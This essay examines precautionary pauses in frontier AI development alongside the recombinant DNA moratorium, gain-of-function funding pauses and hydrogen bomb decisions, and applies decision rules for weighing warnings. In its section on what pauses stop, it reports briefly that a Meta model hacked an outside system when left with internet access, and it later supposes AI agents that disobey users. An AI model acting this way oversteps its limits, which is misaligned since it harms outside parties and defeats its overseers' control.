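# Precautionary pauses on frontier AI development and the weight given to warnings

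## Pauses, warnings and precautionary reasoning

In a precautionary pause, people stop an activity for a time because it may do serious harm, without waiting for proof that it will. In 2026 some of the companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable models at the time) began pausing parts of their own work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In November its rival Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for laws to slow the whole industry, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Others saw no reason to slow down. Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown two days after Amodei and other AI executives first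 proposed it in September, Stanciuc wrote in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). These people disagree both about how dangerous AI is and about how to respond to a warning that nobody can yet prove or refute.

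### What a pause stops, and who can call one

A developer first trains a model, using huge amounts of data and computation to develop its abilities. The developer's staff then test the model and use it internally before the developer releases it to the public. A pause can come at any of these stages, and which dangers it addresses depends on the stage.

Holding back a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), keeps outsiders from misusing a model but doesn't address harm the model causes during development. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company mistakenly left it with internet access. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which reported the disclosure, also said that OpenAI had halted some "internal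 activities" with a new model. Halting internal use addresses such accidents, but someone could still steal the finished model. Only a pause in training keeps the more capable model from existing, and it also delays everything that would have followed.

Pauses are also seldom total. During its August pause, OpenAI stopped some high-risk training and testing but continued most of its research and product work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. People in the industry call this "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

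Some pauses end on a date and others when a condition is met. Anthropic's delay will last until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold without setting a date to resume. It would first train and test at smaller scale to gather evidence that the model behaves as intended. This condition shifts the burden of proof to the company, so critics no longer have to show that the run is dangerous.

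Pauses also differ in who makes them. A single company can stop overnight, and it can commit to a pause in advance. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an internal policy had committed OpenAI to pause once a model reached a set level of cyber capability. But a company that pauses alone bears all the losses while its rivals keep going. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". An industry-wide agreement would spread the losses, provided nobody broke it. A state can compel every developer in its territory, and Amodei wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Developers abroad would escape such a law, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked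 for tools to coordinate the pace across countries as well as companies. A pause that covers a whole field, by agreement or by order, is called a moratorium.

### The precautionary principle

Regulators of chemicals, food and medicines have argued for decades over when an unproven danger should stop an activity. Much of that argument concerns the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which, when harm could be grave, lack of proof is not a good enough reason to go ahead or to do nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that West German environmental policy adopted a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s, and that versions have since entered at least fourteen international documents.

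The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, when damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective protection. This removes one excuse for inaction but leaves open what a government should do instead. Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, but a useful one, because some people demand certainty. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

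The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, which came out of a January 1998 meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists in Wisconsin, goes further than the Rio wording. It covers any threat to health or the environment, grave or not, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". For AI, this would mean that a developer had to show a training run to be safe before starting it. Under the Rio wording, critics would still have to make a case, though it would not need to be conclusive. How heavy the developer's burden is depends on what counts as showing safety, as Sunstein also points out. A company might be able to pass an agreed set of tests, but nobody could prove that AI, or anything else, will never cause harm.

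Sunstein objects that the strong form gives people no direction, because every course of action carries some risk, including inaction. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but it also leaves other patients to die while they wait for good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The Soviet Union moved 400,000 people away from the Chernobyl fallout, and Sunstein doubts that the move was justified on health grounds once the anxiety, depression and suicide it caused are counted. In each case the strong principle forbids both the activity and the precaution against it. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they notice the hazards that come easily to mind.

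The objection applies to AI with little change. Amodei opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because of the good that AI could do. Under the strong precautionary principle, anyone who finds either point plausible has a reason to forbid the pause as well as the training.

One way out is to keep the strong rule but save it for catastrophes. An article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), quotes a version on which society should phase out or heavily restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it could end in catastrophe. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner is more careful still. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when four conditions hold:

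- nobody knows anything about the probabilities;
- the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe;
- the precaution costs very little;
- any alternative may end in catastrophe.

Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that these conditions make the decision easy. Many different rules would give the same advice in such cases, so we learn nothing about hard trade-offs from them. An AI pause would hardly meet the conditions anyway, since it would not be cheap and might not work. Restricting precaution to catastrophes does not help either when both sides can point to one.

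Steel's own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that the force of a precaution should match how plausible and severe the threat is. Others had proposed this in vaguer terms, and Steel makes it more precise with two tests. Any version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how much evidence it requires, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. A precaution passes the test of *consistency* if the version that recommends it does not also recommend against it under the same standard of evidence and level of harm. The test of *efficiency* then favours the least burdensome of the precautions that pass.

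Suppose the version requires postponing the training of a model if there is some scientific evidence that the training could lead to irreversible harm. A six-week delay fails the consistency test only if there is also some scientific evidence that the delay could lead to irreversible harm, which seems implausible. A permanent ban in a single country is more likely to fail, because somebody might produce comparable evidence that less careful developers abroad would take over. Steel's tests therefore tend to favour short and narrow pauses, at least to begin with. This looks like the better of the two replies, although it leaves much open to dispute, chiefly whether the evidence on the two sides is of the same grade.

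Sunstein is closer to this than his attack on the precautionary principle might suggest. Under the principle's weak form, he wants the response to grow with the evidence. A little evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat more might justify telling the public, and stronger evidence might justify controls.

### What waiting is worth

The reason to choose delay as the precaution comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a tract of wild land when development would be permanent and the value of the wild land was uncertain. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop now than one who ignores the prospect of learning.

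In an example with made-up numbers, a dam built today earns 10 in its first decade. After that, there is an even chance that it brings another 40 or does a net 30 of damage because the drowned valley was precious. Building now brings 10 + 5 = 15 on average, so the ordinary calculation favours building. Waiting a decade forgoes the first 10. But if the valley's value becomes clear in the meantime, the builder can go ahead only if the dam would bring the 40. An even chance of 40 is worth 20 on average, so waiting is better even though building now also has a positive expected value.

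The result requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn. If the builder learns nothing during the decade, waiting is worth only 5, and it is better to build at once. If the builder could demolish the dam for free and restore the valley, building now would be worth 30, because the builder could collect the early income and still avoid the bad outcome. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the *quasi-option value*, a term the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis. In the example it is 15, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it. It does not depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses plain averages.

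For AI, the chance to learn matters most. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports pauses like OpenAI's plan to run small experiments before its largest training run. If nobody tests or repairs anything during a pause, it only postpones the same risk. Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. For example, a patient may die before a delayed medicine arrives.

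### A rule for deciding, and what a warning adds

How much evidence to ask for depends on which mistake would be worse, pausing for nothing or going ahead into a disaster. A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if nobody pauses, *r* the share of that chance that the pause removes, *L* the loss if disaster comes, and *C* the cost of pausing, including the benefits that arrive late. Without a pause the expected loss is *p* × *L*. The pause removes a share *r* of it, so the pause pays if

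*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The lowest chance of disaster that justifies pausing is *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*), where *C* is the loss caused by the pause, *r* is the share of the risk it removes, and *L* is the loss caused by the disaster. Suppose the pause removes a quarter of the risk and the disaster would cause a thousand times as much loss as the pause. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (0.25 × 1,000), or 0.4%, so someone who thinks disaster is very unlikely could still have good reason to pause.

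Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much a warning should change *p*. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 projects (1%) are dangerous, and that experts warn about 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the safe ones. They would give 80 true warnings and 990 false alarms, so the probability that a project with a warning is dangerous would be 80 in 1,070, or about 7.5%.

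The warning is probably false, by odds of about twelve to one, but that is a poor reason to ignore it when the stakes are this lopsided. Its 7.5% chance of being true is far above the 0.4% needed to justify a pause. With these numbers, the pause would prevent about nineteen times as much expected loss as it causes.

The starting figure of 1% was already above the 0.4% threshold, so this decision-maker should have paused before hearing any warning. The experts change that decision only if they examine the project and raise no alarm, which lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2% and allows the project to go ahead. A warning can change the decision for sceptics, because it multiplies the odds of danger by eight, enough to bring someone who started at one in 2,000 up to the threshold. It can't move anyone who starts at exactly zero, which is the chance Huang gives to the world ending by 2030.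 He may well allow for lesser dangers, though, since weeks earlier he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

The factor of eight comes entirely from the ratio of 80% to 10%. A warning carries no information if someone would give it whether or not the danger was real. The investor Michael Burry argued along these lines in September 2026, according to the Chinese report *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026). He reportedly said that a slowdown favours the companies already in front, and that talk of dangerously powerful products is good publicity before a sale of shares. His argument is about the rate of false alarms. It has less force against warnings that go against the warner's own interests, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from its new security measures.

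The number of people giving a warning can also mislead. If a second person reached the same conclusion independently, and their warning was as reliable as the first, the chance of danger would rise from 7.5% to about 39%. If the second person is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 7.5%. Most real cases fall somewhere in between, because experts in one field read the same papers and talk to each other.

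### Where the rule is fragile

Nobody has measured *r* or *L* for an AI pause, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Share of risk removed (*r*) | Loss compared with cost (*L* ÷ *C*) | Pause pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 25% | 50 | 8% |
| 5% | 50 | 40% |

With a 7.5% chance of disaster, the pause is worthwhile in the top two rows and not in the bottom two. Much of the public disagreement can be placed somewhere in this table. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposes a slowdown because he thinks market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, as Kitson reported in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). If customers refuse to use AI agents that disobey them, laboratories will fix the problem anyway and an imposed pause removes little extra risk. This is an argument for a small *r*, which a person could accept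 while thinking *p* is quite high.

The rule also works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If *L* is a billion times *C*, a pause that removes a quarter of the risk is worthwhile at a chance of four in a billion, so anybody could justify halting anything by describing a large enough disaster. Sunstein thinks a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention. At one in a billion he would not make a huge investment, "unless the harm would be truly catastrophic", and much of the argument about AI concerns that exception. A sensible safeguard is to require a scientifically plausible route to the disaster before multiplying, as even Sunstein's version of the strong principle does. But relying on expected values can also lead to too little caution. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly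 less on average. They buy insurance for the same reason, and a society with the same preference would pause somewhat sooner than the rule implies.

A pause may add risk of its own, which the rule as written leaves out. Counting the added risk as a cost fixes this. In the example, the pause removes a quarter of 7.5%, or about 1.9 percentage points. If it also raises the chance of an equally bad disaster by two points, say because a more reckless developer takes the lead, it does more harm than good even if it has no other costs. Amodei called a general stop "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announced Anthropic's delay. The two positions are compatible, because the added risk depends on how long a pause lasts and who joins it. A six-week pause at one company gives rivals far less chance to get ahead than an open-ended halt would.

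Finally, the rule treats each warning as if it were the only one. With the figures above, the chance that ten separate warnings all prove false is about 46%. Pausing for each would have been right, but the public would quite possibly have sat through ten pauses with nothing to show for them. Even a true warning can look false afterwards if the pause prevented the disaster. People who have lived through this will be slower to heed an eleventh warning. That loss of trust is a harm of pausing today and should be included in *C*.

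## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone a set of experiments that nobody had shown to be dangerous. That pause lasted seven months. Forty years later the US government stopped funding some research that made influenza and two other viruses more harmful or more contagious. It planned to pause the funding for less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three. The government has since imposed another pause, which was still in effect in late November 2026.

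### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. To copy it, they inserted the foreign DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and duplicate, then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli* and let the bacteria multiply. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy appointed a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist.

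Berg had already dropped his own plan to put a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists now requesting plasmids wanted to do the same type of experiment. Berg recalled being "really shocked" by this.

The committee published its letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. New DNA might therefore spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment:

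- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when such bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They also urged caution in joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask anyone to stop. The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the molecules from spreading. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, was to set up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and an international meeting would review progress early the next year. The pause therefore had a narrow scope, a condition for ending and a plan of work from the start.

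The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would hold back worthwhile experiments. The letter cites four of the eleven for building recombinant molecules, so they were asking for a halt that would set back their own research. That is a good reason to think they were sincere, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, because they and everyone else had hardly any data on the hazards.

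Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which describes it as the first voluntary one in the history of science. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could yet do the work. It was also easier, Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008, because most researchers in the field in the 1970s were at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

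### Asilomar and the matching of precautions to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Lawyers and journalists also attended. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead with suitable containment barriers. They wrote that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment, start strict, and change as knowledge improved, and they set out four levels of containment. In the table, a host is the organism that receives the foreign DNA, and a vector is the plasmid or virus that carries it in.

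| Level | Main laboratory precautions | Hosts and vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes |
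| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure so that air flows inward | Weakened, so that they multiply poorly outside the laboratory | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, filtered or incinerated exhaust air | Rigorously tested to confirm that they stay confined | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

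Perhaps the most useful idea at the meeting was to weaken the host bacteria. Biologists could breed bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory and pair them with plasmids that cannot move to other bacteria. Berg and his co-organisers expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The approach suited people who had no way to estimate the risk, because it would reduce the risk whatever its size.

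The participants lifted the pause for some of the experiments in the letter and kept it for others. Scientists could now put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria if they used a weakened host in a moderate-risk laboratory. Experiments with toxin genes or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms remained prohibited, as did cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. The organisers said little was known about how laboratory bacteria fared outside the laboratory and asked for research on it. They also acknowledged that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they feared.

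### How the rules loosened

In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines that were binding on researchers at institutions it funded. Private companies could follow them voluntarily. The guidelines kept four levels of physical containment, added grades of weakened bacteria, and prohibited the most worrying experiments. Some local politicians wanted stricter limits. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier work that the guidelines allowed for several months, until a panel of residents recommended letting it resume with extra safeguards.

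The evidence for loosening the guidelines came mostly from tests of the bacterium itself. Nearly everyone used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories for decades. When volunteers swallowed it, it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen, because a bacterium needs many genes working together to colonise people and make them ill. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which bacteria cannot remove. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make a working animal protein inside *E. coli*.

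Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH then ran one of the feared experiments. Their team put the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. None of the mice caught the virus. The group published the result in 1979, the year NIH's first major relaxation of its rules took effect. Within a few years most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

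Fears about K-12 thus proved largely unfounded, although the tests did not show that toxin genes or dangerous pathogens were safe to work with. The timing also matters when a pause is justified by what people can learn from it. Scientists spent the seven-month pause agreeing on how to resume, and did most of the decisive research two to four years after it ended, when they were already doing recombinant DNA work under restrictions.

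Nobody seems to have moved work abroad to escape the moratorium, which was short and international. The guidelines, however, did affect where and how some work was done. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a high-containment laboratory to clone the human insulin gene. Contamination spoiled the experiment. The team's rivals, working with the new company Genentech, cloned the gene first. They avoided the strictest requirements by building it chemically instead of taking it from human cells.

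The guidelines are still in force after many revisions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". The agency was still considering the draft in late November.

### What people have made of Asilomar

Admirers regard the recombinant DNA pause as a model of self-restraint because scientists warned about their own work, stopped, and resumed with safeguards that they could relax. Berg noted in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments with no known harm to public health. Campaigners, including the organisers of the 2023 letter on AI, have cited the pause as an example ever since it happened.

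Recombinant DNA research's clean safety record is probably due more to a lack of danger than to the precautions, since the record stayed clean after NIH removed most of them.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but came to think the pause was a mistake. He argued at Asilomar for lifting the moratorium and later campaigned against the guidelines. He thought scientists had frightened the public about dangers they had no evidence for, invited politicians to regulate their work, and held up research on cancer viruses. He and Berg disagreed about the burden of proof. Watson wanted some sign of danger before anyone stopped work, while Berg's committee thought that not knowing the risks was reason enough to pause when the result might spread by itself. The committee's position is close to what was later called the precautionary principle.

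Watson's complaint seems stronger against the guidelines than against the letter. In 1974 nobody had tested the danger by feeding the bacteria to mice, and seven months was not long to wait for agreed safeguards. But the restrictions on tumour-virus DNA lasted more than four years, and it is fair to ask why this obvious test was not done sooner.

Other critics thought the scientists had asked too few questions. The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, largely to keep the meeting on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Forty years later the scholars Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that Asilomar had reduced a public question to the technical one of how to contain a bacterium. Only people who understood bacteria could then take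 part, and nobody had to discuss what the technology was for.

Leaving weapons off the agenda mattered, because at about this time the Soviet Union secretly began a large programme to make biological weapons with genetic engineering. Laboratory safety measures in California could not stop it. But a meeting of biologists probably could not have done much either, and a wider agenda might have prevented them from agreeing on anything within a week.

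### Bird flu and the laboratory accidents

In gain-of-function research on pathogens, scientists alter a virus or microbe so that it spreads more easily, infects new hosts or causes worse disease. They hope to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic and to prepare for them. The organism may be dangerous before anyone alters it, so the reassurance biologists drew from K-12 does not apply.

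The dispute began in 2011, when Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands each submitted a paper on changing H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread among mammals. The virus is often fatal in people but rarely passes between them. The journals' editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, to review the papers for possible misuse. There was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary moratorium, which they expected to last 60 days. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed work a year later. New US rules followed within weeks.

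A series of accidents then reopened the question. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper that NIH commissioned, mentions mishaps with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in US government laboratories before the 2014 pause. None of these came from gain-of-function work, but they mattered as evidence of how often experienced laboratories make mistakes, and a mistake with an enhanced flu virus could be far worse.

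### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, through the air. SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that had each killed hundreds of people. The pause covered every federal agency, so researchers could not take a rejected project to another one. An agency head could grant an exception only if the work was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* emphasises that the work had to be urgent as well as necessary.

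The pause was narrower in other ways. Researchers could still study natural strains, use computer models, and work with isolated viral genes that could not produce an infectious virus (U.S. Government, 2014). The government stopped contract work already under way, but it could only ask researchers on grants to stop voluntarily. Researchers with private or foreign funding could continue, although officials encouraged them to stop too.

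NIH first identified 18 affected projects, and complaints came within days. At a meeting that month, MERS researchers objected that they needed to adapt the virus to mice to have a small animal for testing treatments, KBIA (2014) reported. Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland called it "potentially the worst time" for a pause because new human cases were appearing. Another scientist, Stacey Schultz-Cherry, had received an order that also stopped her surveillance of circulating flu, which officials later said they had not intended. By December the government had exempted all five MERS mouse studies and two flu studies, according to KRCU Public Radio (2014). NIH director Francis Collins told the *New York Times* that the final count was 21 affected projects and 10 exceptions, as repeated in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

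Officials released nearly half of the projects they had stopped. This suggests that the first list was too broad, at least for the MERS mouse work. It also shows that an exception clause can fix such mistakes fairly quickly when there are few enough projects for someone to read each case.

Officials spent the pause deliberating. The biosecurity board was to take six months to prepare its advice, and the government three more to write a policy. NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits, and its assessment ran to 1,000 pages. Fouchier doubted from the start that it would help. He told NPR that any numbers would be disputable and that in the end "it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere". He had an interest in the outcome, but the difficulty was real. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked at Gryphon, titled a later article *Basic Scholarship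 in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents*. Rowe and Martin had been able to test the feared bacterium in mice, but nobody could run an equally decisive test of how often a pandemic virus escapes, or of how many lives a gain-of-function study might one day save.

The board finished in June 2016 and, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts, recommended lifting the pause once the government had a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals. With that system in place, NIH ended the pause on 19 December 2017 in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The scientific disagreement continued under the new policy.

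Under the new system, a federal panel reviewed proposals to create enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death. Applicants had to meet eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that no less risky method would answer the question equally well.

CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported reactions to the decision. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a longtime critic of such experiments, called the system "a small step forward" but found a flaw in the rule about safer alternatives. If a researcher asks whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the project always passes. The researcher has to prove that the project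 meets the rule, but can do so by choosing a suitable question. Lipsitch also thought the answer was of little use, because every natural strain is different. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see the reviews working before the pause ended. Paul Duprex, who worked with viruses at Boston University, said the pause had led to years of uncertainty and to time spent justifying research instead of doing it.

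It is harder to tell whether foreign or privately funded laboratories took up the stalled experiments. At least one laboratory, Kawaoka's, changed its methods instead. During the pause, his group used a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells. He planned to propose, once the pause ended, testing how those mutations affect the virus's replication.

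### Renewed restrictions since 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument. Some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory, while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. Concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China, where the pandemic began, led the Biden administration to widen its reviews, as described in Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The Trump administration suspended the new policy before it took effect, according to Reason (2025).

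In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts found its wording so vague that it could cover useful and fairly safe studies.

Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. Many were for basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, which aimed to find targets for new drugs and vaccines. An NIH official had flagged another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible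 suspension.

The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. In the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), officials replaced case-by-case approval of the most dangerous work with a ban on federal funding. The ban extends to any biological agent, where the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. It applies when research could seriously harm society and is meant to achieve any of seven outcomes, does achieve one, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

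- more harmful effects, including through the creation of "mirror" organisms, which would use mirror images of life's normal molecules;
- disruption of immunity or of a vaccine's protection;
- resistance to treatments, or escape from detection;
- greater stability or easier spread;
- infection of new hosts or tissues;
- greater vulnerability of people, animals or plants to the agent;
- the return of an extinct or eradicated agent.

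Research that might have such an outcome, but probably will not, can go to an independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. An outcome counts as possible if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Researchers must certify in writing which category their work falls into. If they fail to recognise and report banned work, they can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

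These rules still allow two kinds of research. Purely computational research, including the design of new agents, remains legal and fundable unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. Privately funded research is also outside the ban, although universities that receive federal funds must report risky work that others pay for. The government says it would need new legislation to stop all such research in the United States, and it encourages other countries to stop theirs.

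The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted investment in safer facilities and training instead. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter control for years, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thought its purpose was to chill all research on infectious disease.

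The answer depends on guidance that agencies were due to issue by mid-November 2026. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the flagged projects would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still showed those projects as paused and recorded no such guidance from NIH.

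## The hydrogen bomb and the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium

In October 1949 eight scientific advisers to the US government recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier, so anyone weighing the advice had to consider what a hostile rival would do if the United States held back, a question the biologists of 1974 hardly had to face. President Harry Truman overruled the advisers three months later. By 1958 both countries had the hydrogen bomb, and that year they and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years.

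### The advice of October 1949

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make the nuclei of light atoms fuse. Its main fuel is deuterium, a cheap and plentiful form of hydrogen, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion. In 1949 people called the hydrogen bomb the "Super", and nobody knew how to make one work.

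The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super. The commission consulted its advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the hydrogen bomb project a better than even chance of producing, within five years, a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. It warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so the country would have to more or less build the bomb to learn whether it was feasible. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme. The same report asked for more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so the members were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

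They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb. They wrote that using it would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians, and that a bomb with no upper limit on its power "might become a weapon of genocide". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. The six also hoped that American restraint would set an example and limit future wars.

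The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they attached the condition that the President invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country that broke it would eventually have to test, and American instruments would probably detect the test. They had good reason to think so, since a few weeks earlier the air filters on an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test.

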